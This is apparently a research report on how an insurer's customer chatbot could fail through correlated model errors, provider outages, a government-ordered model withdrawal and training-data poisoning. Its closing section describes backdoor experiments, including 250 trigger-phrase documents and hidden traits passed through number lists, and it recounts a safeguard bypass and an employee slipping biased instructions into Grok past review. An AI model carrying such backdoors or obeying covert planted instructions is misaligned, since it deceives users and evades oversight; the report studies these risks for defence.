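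Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to test a particular pair of models. The insurer would plant errors among the chatbot's answers and compare the share of them that the checking model misses with the share it misses of the chatbot's own errors. If the checker misses 10% of the planted errors but 30% of the chatbot's own, the ratio is 3, meaning the checker is three times as likely to miss the errors it was bought to catch. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem did not run this test, but recommends repeating it whenever either model changes.

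### A simulated hiring market

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to test the theory of monoculture in hiring. In one simulation, every firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfair exclusion. The share without an interview was a little higher when all the models came from one company, or when each firm used a recent model from a different company, and much higher when every firm used the same model.

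In further simulations, 30 firms each had one job to fill from 60 applicants. The results matched Peng and Garg's predictions. When all the firms shared a model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better. Someone who applied to 30 of these firms was only about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

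By the human ratings, the firms themselves did best when they used recent models from different companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen models would have, but they were more accurate, and accuracy mattered more in this simulation.

### Whether difficult questions explain the agreement

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that these measurements depend heavily on what one counts as independent. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly revisiting his own result.

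Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, so that any model gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, so that any model gets them right 10% of the time. Two models answer independently. Each gets half the test right overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 25% of questions. But both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% of the whole test. The models appear to fail together more often than chance would predict only because some questions are harder than others.

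The same applies to the choice of wrong answer. Suppose models that get a question wrong choose one tempting option 80% of the time and two implausible ones 10% of the time each. Two unconnected models that both get it wrong will choose the same wrong option 66% of the time. That is twice the chance figure for HELM and slightly more than the 60% Kim and colleagues found there.

Jo and colleagues allowed for this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its basic form,

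P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. With θ = 1 and a = 1, a model has an 84% chance on a question with d = 0 but only a 16% chance if d = −2. The theory assumes that once ability and difficulty are known, models answer independently, so any correlation left over is a sign of something else they share. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, which made 56,168 items on HELM. A tempting wrong option then counts as a hard item.

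They first fitted a version that treated every item as equally difficult, and found high correlations, much as Kim and Goel had. When they let difficulty vary between items, the correlations on HELM shrank a lot, and some became slightly negative. The correlations on Hugging Face also shrank, but some remained.

However, the method estimates each question's difficulty from the same models it is comparing. If ten copies of one model sat a test, they would all miss the same questions. The method would rate those questions as nearly impossible and the rest as trivial, leaving no correlation to attribute to similarity. Much the same happened when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM. The excess correlation almost disappeared, then returned as they added models from other companies, whose different mistakes showed that the questions weren't impossible. Among simpler models that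 predict people's incomes, forty of one type also looked independent until they added other types to the comparison.

The low correlation on HELM could therefore mean that its models are fairly independent or that they are all alike, and Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which. They do conclude that the Hugging Face leaderboard contains some monoculture, because its models formed two clusters when they allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one. The clusters seemed to match the models' developers and families, but did not match strengths in particular subjects.

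They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so data alone cannot show which baseline is right. They advise deciding in advance which kinds of agreement are innocent, trying several reasonable baselines, and investigating if the answers differ.

Neither side has refuted the other. Kim and Goel showed that models fail together, often with the same wrong answer, much more than their accuracy alone would predict. Jo and colleagues accept those observations but showed that they don't prove the models are unduly alike. Goel and colleagues had also examined question difficulty, and found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. But they were testing whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with capability, whereas Jo and colleagues were asking how much similarity there is to begin with.

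For the insurer, how often both models fail together matters more than how far that rate exceeds any baseline. If both models misinterpret an exclusion clause, customers get the wrong answer whether the cause is a badly written clause or similar training. The remedy does depend on the cause, since rewriting the clause would help with bad wording, while a model built from different data might help with similar training. A question that is "hard" in this analysis is hard only for the models in the sample, and a claims handler might find it easy.

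### Programs that fail the same tests

Software engineering offers a useful comparison. Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

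In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and test code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million random inputs, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. The failures were concentrated in two of the program's 15 conditions. Many agents had drawn the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent the mistake.

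Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times per million.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test, with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little and rewording the request hardly at all. Even the best pairing of two models was no more reliable than the best single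 model. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs failing different tests often had the same underlying fault. Their calculation treats tests within each category as equally hard, so Jo and colleagues' objection applies here too.

In this study, the stronger models' failures were less correlated, which is the opposite of what Kim and Goel found. The kind of task may explain the difference. Weak models make common programming mistakes that strong ones avoid. For one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. On a multiple-choice test, the mistakes a strong model still makes are likely to be on questions where a wrong option is especially plausible. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that more capable models may not make more similar mistakes in every use.

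Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before AI coding tools were common. They tested programs in pairs, counting a failure only when both programs failed. For one task, they selected programs that failed once in 10,000 tests on average. If these programs failed independently, a pair would be 10,000 times as reliable as a single program. Pairs of human programs were 168 times as reliable, pairs of AI programs about 3,300 times, and pairs with one of each about 6,300 times. On another task, the human pairs were more reliable than the AI pairs. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single leftover fault can distort figures for such reliable programs. But mixed pairs did best in almost all of their comparisons, which suggests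 that an AI program is less likely to fail on the same tests as a human program than as another AI program.

### Forecasts and estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro compares this correlation with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and describes the three models as a single oracle with some noise.

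That conclusion is too strong because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three models that answered 50% to everything would all have an error of −0.5 when an event happened and +0.5 when it didn't, so their errors would be perfectly correlated without any shared belief about the world. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from the definition. The human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so we can't use it to estimate how much.

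Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The sample was too small to rule out a modest influence.

Numerical estimates avoid the problem of a yes-or-no outcome. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. If N estimates have errors with an average correlation r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. For r = 0.59, this is about 1.65 independent estimates with 30 models and about 1.7 with an unlimited number. Errors were not noticeably more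 correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

### What a second provider adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to the insurer's question. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

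P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two equally accurate models that seldom err, ρ means nearly the same thing as β. When Gorbett and colleagues used one simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity, ρ was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Even the lower figure is well above 0.10, the top of the range engineers use for β in safety hardware.

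Suppose the insurer's models each accept 20% of false claims. Two models from the same family (ρ = 0.36) would both accept 9.8% of them, and two from different families (ρ = 0.26) would both accept 8.2%. But if the model from the other family accepts 25%, the second figure rises to 9.5% and the benefit nearly disappears. The measured results were similar. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, mixing families raised the rate slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

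They also describe a check that works without an answer key. The insurer could ask both models whether a policy covers a certain leak and, separately, whether it excludes the same leak. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share at least one error. In tests of the models' written answers, such checks proved that at least 11% of the claims two models agreed on were false, while the true share was as high as 37%. The checks missed the remaining errors because those errors did not contradict each other.

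Taking a vote among more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

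*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that picking the most accurate models is best when their errors are independent, and argues that a more varied set can do better when they are not. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models in groups chosen for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than models in equally capable groups, but the difference was within the margin of error.

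All of these tests concern accidental mistakes. On security weaknesses, Ghanem cites a 2025 analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities, and the models differed only slightly, making broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem attributes this to companies training their models largely on the same public code, which changing provider doesn't avoid. However, flaws in the code that models write are only indirect evidence of whether a weakness in one provider's own safeguards carries over to another's.

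## Outages and withdrawals of models that many people depend on

A second provider can keep the insurer's chatbot running during an outage only if the two providers don't fail at the same time. The evidence on this comes from user complaints, providers' status pages, and the explanations providers sometimes publish afterwards. These records exist because somebody noticed that a service had stopped, so they would probably not include a case where the chatbot kept answering but misread the policy exclusions.

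### Counting bad days

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that an online service isn't working. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud platforms AWS and Microsoft Azure. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

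Each service has a different threshold, so these figures don't mean that Claude was 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT's median is 1,500 reports a day and Claude's is 20. For a day to count, there must then be more than 15,000 reports for ChatGPT but only 200 for Claude. A fault that drew 5,000 complaints about each service would count against Claude alone. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports for any of the AI services, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

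Claude's threshold was also low because it received almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025. The median is the 236th-lowest day, so if all the quiet days rank lowest, it falls on about the 41st-lowest of the remaining 276 days. Roughly 85% of those 276 days would then lie above the median. As more people started using Claude, ordinary complaints alone would have pushed its daily total closer to the threshold. Dividing reports by each service's number of users would give a fairer comparison, though programmers in the middle of a task may still complain more readily than people asking for recipes.

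The increase matters as a measure of dependence. If a service fails as often as before but has ten times as many users, each failure disrupts ten times as many people. ChatGPT seems to have improved by this measure, since its median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

Providers also publish the percentage of time their services were available. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for business services. A target of 99.9% would have allowed about two hours. OpenAI (2025) cautions that its figures combine all models, subscription tiers and types of error, so a customer's experience may differ. For example, if a model that handles 5% of requests fails for a whole day, the combined figure counts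 this as only 5% of a day's downtime, even though a deployer that uses that model loses it for the whole day.

### What causes the outages

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected outage records for eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. OpenAI's services were also better isolated from one another, so a fault in one was less likely to spread. This is better evidence than Ookla's count, in which Claude also had more failures, but it relies on each provider's own reports, and a company that announces every small fault will look worse than one that doesn't.

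Providers' internal records contain more information about causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the engine that runs the model, and operations. None of these categories concerns what the model learned in training. A second model with completely different training would therefore not help during an outage if it ran on the same failed equipment.

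On 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended routine work to more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. This caused errors in ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic started dropping traffic in other regions. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes in total.

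Two days later OpenAI caused an outage itself by installing a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service for logins and other essential functions (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers reversed the update after about 51 minutes. A bug then stopped the deployment system from blocking the bad configuration properly, and an automated process installed it again, causing another 34 minutes of errors. On both days, automation that normally protects or maintains the service caused a second disruption just after the first had ended.

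Spare equipment doesn't always help. In another incident, OpenAI lost one copy of a regional database during cloud maintenance, and the remaining database capacity could not handle the full workload. Shared logins are another weakness. When ChatGPT failed on 20 April 2026, some people also could not log in to Codex or the developer website (OpenAI, 2026). An insurer whose staff use ChatGPT and whose chatbot uses OpenAI's API may regard these as separate tools, but one fault can stop both.

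### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of each other. The table reconstructs the day from the companies' status notices and press reports, with all times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Claude Sonnet 5 has errors, which Anthropic logs as a separate incident |
| About 13:23 | Several other Claude models start to return errors |
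| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 14:17 | Cursor, a programming tool that runs on outside models, reports errors from Anthropic |
| 14:43 | A routing error starts to keep some people out of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix, but later records more errors |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

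All three services therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. Not every user lost access, and some models kept working. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, includes a list of the models with errors that Anthropic called exhaustive. Sonnet 5 is not on the list, so a deployer that could switch to it might have stayed with Anthropic throughout the longer incident. Notebookcheck also reports that Google did not announce a Gemini outage, although Downdetector received around 500 reports about Gemini.

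Anthropic blamed its outage on an infrastructure issue and OpenAI blamed a routing error, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

Anthropic is one of SpaceX's compute partners. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported that SpaceX was renting Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month. If the Memphis outage hit that building, a single fault could have stopped both Grok and some of Claude's models. The timing fits a shared fault fairly well. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the first confirmed failure, but by its own times Claude's errors began about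 seven minutes earlier. Companies may take a few minutes to detect a fault, so that gap doesn't rule out a shared one. Neither company has said that the outages had the same cause, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that it isn't clear which partners were affected.

Mathrubhumi's *Microsoft Azure-linked AI outage?* raises two other possible causes of ChatGPT's failure. One is a fault in Microsoft's cloud, but CircleID found nothing in the status notices to establish a shared cloud or network failure. The other comes from a user quoted in the article, who wondered whether people leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. This is consistent with the order of events, because ChatGPT's problems began 80 minutes after Claude's, but OpenAI's routing error could explain them without any extra users. In a different incident, OpenAI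 found that a routing change had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and overloaded it for about 40 minutes. OpenAI could test whether extra users caused the 3 September failure by checking whether requests rose sharply before 14:43.

Users leaving a failed service could plausibly overload another, even if that didn't happen that day. Suppose two equally large providers each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and half its traffic moves to the other, demand on the second provider reaches 105% of its capacity. A fallback that works for one deployer can therefore fail when thousands use it at once, particularly if their software switches automatically.

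As with Jo and colleagues' test questions, the strength of the evidence for a shared cause depends on the baseline, which here is how long three unrelated outages would overlap by chance. If each service is down 1% of the time, at random, all three will be down together for about half a minute a year, and 34 minutes of overlap would take around 65 years to build up. However, Chu and colleagues found strong weekly and monthly patterns in the failures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, so outages probably don't occur at random times. In the extreme case where every outage falls within the same 40 hours of the week, the expected overlap rises to about nine minutes a year, and 34 minutes would take less than four years. A link between Claude and Grok through Memphis would make the overlap even less surprising.

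In the beta-factor model, a fault in Memphis that stopped both Claude and Grok would count towards β, the share of failures with a common cause, but OpenAI's routing error would not. The insurer can't estimate β from the failures on 3 September until it knows which of these happened, and its two contracts don't specify which data centres its providers rent. Those data centres might also change. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' financial filings and found that the rental had grown by October to two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice from early 2027.

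Organisations that depended on these services could do little but wait. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a notice to staff and students, reported the OpenAI outage, then the problems with Claude, and could give no estimate of when OpenAI would restore service. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) shows that Cursor announced the Anthropic fault 51 minutes after Anthropic posted its first notice. Cursor's incident lasted 2 hours and 14 minutes.

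### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An outage is an accident that the provider wants to end, but a provider can also withdraw a model deliberately. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a government order.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account. The company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The directive cited national security and required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

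CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it considered this necessary to ensure compliance. It did not explain why this was necessary, but a company that sells access over the internet may not know its users' nationality. The problem is worse when another company deploys the model, since Anthropic would have no direct relationship with the people using, for example, an insurer's chatbot. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

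The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said officials had told it that the government acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic described this as a narrow technique that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass.

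Anthropic also defended its testing. It said its staff had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, together spending thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass set a standard that would stop almost all releases of new advanced models if applied to every company. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

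Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government published no technical case to compare with the company's account. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the order was justified. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) reported ordinary technical trouble with Fable 5 on 7 July, so the model was back in service by then.

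Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for eighteen days, more than 20 times the total disruption that Uptime Institute calculated for the Claude API over three months. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most deployers could have moved to a slightly weaker one. Deployers whose products relied on abilities that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 offered had a harder choice, and they could not know how long they would have to wait. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, which might have persuaded some customers to do nothing for a few days.

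### One employee's change to Grok

One person inside the company can also end up with the power to change a model for everyone. At about 3:15 am Pacific Time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, changed the standing instructions for the Grok account that answers questions on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball.

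xAI said the next day that the change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that it broke company policy and that the person responsible had got around the normal review of changes. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

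The model's weights had not changed and the service never went down, so monitoring availability would not have revealed the problem. People noticed because the answers were absurd. A less conspicuous instruction, such as one to mention a certain company favourably when someone asks about home insurance, could have lasted much longer. The incident affected Grok's own account on X, so a deployer using the model through the API with its own instructions would probably not have been affected. But providers can also add instructions to API requests, and deployers usually can't see them.

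Publishing the instructions lets outsiders look for bias in them. It doesn't prove that the company uses the published version, though it would make a secret change more embarrassing if someone exposed it.

### The security case for central control

The same powers make a hosted model safer in some ways. A provider that sees every request can spot misuse, fix a weakness for all its users at once and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can do this for open-weight models once people have downloaded them. It adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards from these models and run them where nobody is monitoring.

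Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently block every jailbreak, so it tries to make each one either narrow or very hard to find, and monitors for successful attacks so it can stop them quickly. For this monitoring, it required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, a policy it admits customers disliked. For the insurer, this would mean that a month of conversations about burst pipes, some with names and addresses, sat on the provider's servers. Central monitoring protects the public against misuse, but it also gives thieves more private data to steal.

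Central updates have a similar drawback, because a faulty update can reach as many users as a good one, as OpenAI's configuration change did on 25 July. OpenAI responded by extending its testing and monitoring periods to catch such problems before a change reaches all users. That is sensible for routine updates, but when criminals are already exploiting a weakness, a slow release leaves some products exposed for longer. A provider therefore needs a faster procedure for urgent fixes and has to accept that these will sometimes break things.

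The June withdrawal is good evidence that Anthropic can recall a model from hundreds of millions of people at short notice. If Fable 5 had been dangerous, that ability would have been a strong argument for hosting it only on Anthropic's servers. But withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can do the same thing with another. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, the order barely hindered attackers, though it greatly inconvenienced Fable's users.

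Withdrawing a model often benefits different people from those it harms. If a model can help criminals break into hospitals, the whole public gains when the provider withdraws it, but deployers lose a product they rely on. A deployer that considers only its own business will therefore undervalue the provider's ability to withdraw a model. This is a reason not to leave decisions about which weights to release entirely to those who want to use them.

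However, the argument for central control is much stronger for some uses than for others. The worry about Fable 5 was that it might help people find flaws in software, which the insurer's chatbot doesn't need to do. The chatbot needs to read a policy accurately and hand over to a human when necessary. If a less powerful open-weight model can do this, the insurer could run its own copy without adding much to the risks that make it useful to be able to recall a model.

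### What each fallback covers

A deployer has four main ways to protect itself. It can sign up with a second provider, use a router that sends each request to one of several models, keep an open-weight model on its own machines, or have people do the work. These options differ in which of the four central failures they help with.

| Fallback | Outage | Wrong answers | Security | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
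| Second provider | Good, unless both share a host or the second is overloaded | Weak, because models share many errors | Mixed: one can replace the other, but both handle customer data | Good if only one provider changes its terms or withdraws a model |
| Routing among models | Good, but the router can fail too | Useful only if something detects the error | Mixed: an attacker may find the weakest model or attack the router | Good if the models have different owners |
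| Local open-weight model | Good, if the deployer's own machines work | Prevents surprise updates but keeps existing flaws | Keeps data in-house, but the deployer must do the patching | Best, since nobody can switch off the copy |
| People | Good for short periods | Good, since staff can check the policy | Fairly good, though people can be deceived | Good, but expensive if the withdrawal lasts |

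Deployers are usually advised to have a second provider, which works well when only one company has an outage. On 3 September, whether this helped would have depended on which two providers a deployer used. One with contracts for Claude and Grok could have lost both for almost three hours, while one with Claude and Gemini would probably have had at least one working model. Ticong (2026) observes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little good when several services fail together. Such days are rare, and the insurer will have many more on which only one provider fails. It should ask both providers where their models run, and whether either could still serve it if a particular data centre or cloud region closed.

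Using two providers reduces a company's control over the insurer more than it reduces a government's. If Anthropic doubled its prices, the insurer could move to OpenAI, but a US order covering all advanced models would apply to both companies. A provider in another country might help, but it would also expose the insurer to a second government's rules.

Routing makes the switch faster because software can detect a failure and send the next request to another model, which can come from the same company. During the June withdrawal, a router could have moved work from Fable 5 to another Claude model, and on 3 September it could have tried Sonnet 5. Cursor is built on several models, but requests for the failed Claude models still returned errors that day, which suggests that having several models isn't enough by itself. A company has to decide in advance which model replaces which, and whether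 to switch without asking the user.

The replacement also has to answer questions well. Instructions that work well with one model may produce poor answers from another, and a router that silently moves customers to an untested model can replace an obvious outage with wrong answers that are harder to notice. The insurer could reduce this risk by sending the backup a small share of real questions every day and having staff compare the answers. The test would also show whether the contract, the passwords and the software still work.

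A local backup model offers the most protection against decisions made elsewhere, although a government could still forbid the insurer to use it. But the insurer has to keep paying for machines that can handle all its customers, even though they may sit idle for most of the year. If it neglects security fixes because it rarely uses the backup, the backup may be the easiest part of the system to attack.

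People are in some respects still the best fallback. A claims handler can look up the exclusion clause, and nothing suggests that the handler will make the same mistakes as the model. But finding enough of them is difficult. Suppose an insurer's chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day, spread evenly, and each would take a person ten minutes. A three-hour outage would affect 250 conversations, which 14 people could handle if they were all available at once. An 18-day withdrawal would require about 42 people working eight-hour shifts every day. An insurer that has cut its call centre because of the chatbot won't have that many people, or staff who remember how to do the job.

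So the insurer would do best to combine fallbacks, which financial regulators' continuity rules may require anyway. For the first few hours, it could switch to another provider's model and keep the telephone lines open for urgent claims. If the first provider's model stayed unavailable for weeks, the insurer could move routine questions to a local model and leave difficult ones to staff.

Wrong answers and attacks are harder to plan for because the main model still appears to work, and none of these fallbacks starts until somebody notices a problem. The insurer could have staff check a random sample of answers every week. A sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of conversations. The chance falls to about 5% if the fault affects only one conversation in 10,000, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would aim for a fault that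 rare.

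## Experiments in which attackers corrupt the feedback

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by corrupting some of the data it learns from. The model then misbehaves only when a particular word or subject (the trigger) comes up, which can make the fault rare enough to escape the insurer's weekly check. Experiments on such attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker controls. In some, the attacker writes whole training records. In others, the attacker can only change the labels on existing records, or can only enter text and click one of two rating buttons, as every chatbot user can.

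### Attackers who write training records

An attacker who publishes web pages, or who works for a contractor that writes training examples, can write entire training records. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. That requirement would protect large models, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is a lot of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.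 For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. An attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave similar results.

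Clean data may fail to cancel the poison because most of it has nothing to do with the trigger. Each poisoned record shifts the model's weights slightly towards linking the trigger with the bad behaviour, while a clean record about recipes shifts them in an unrelated direction. Adding a million more recipes would reduce the poisoned share of the data but leave the link in place. To break it, the provider would need records that contain the trigger and show normal behaviour, but it doesn't know what the trigger is. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

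When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone, one of the backdoors slowly weakened. They did not test preference training, or whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that providers normally apply afterwards. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some reason to think that later training weakens the effects of poisoning. In that study, models learned from poisoned public discussions to favour one name over another. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. All three models are very small by current standards.

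### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some cases, adding clean data makes an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's outputs can carry statistical traces of its instructions, which another copy of the same model can pick up. A fresh copy trained on these poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

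Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can associate German with either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect then stays hidden because ordinary conversations don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists show the same task without Michael and without the traces of German, so training associates German with the name instead. A simple regression model expresses this as

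L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where L is how much of the trait appears when the trigger is present, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists associating the trait with the task and with the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the similarity to the measured 72% doesn't confirm the theory.

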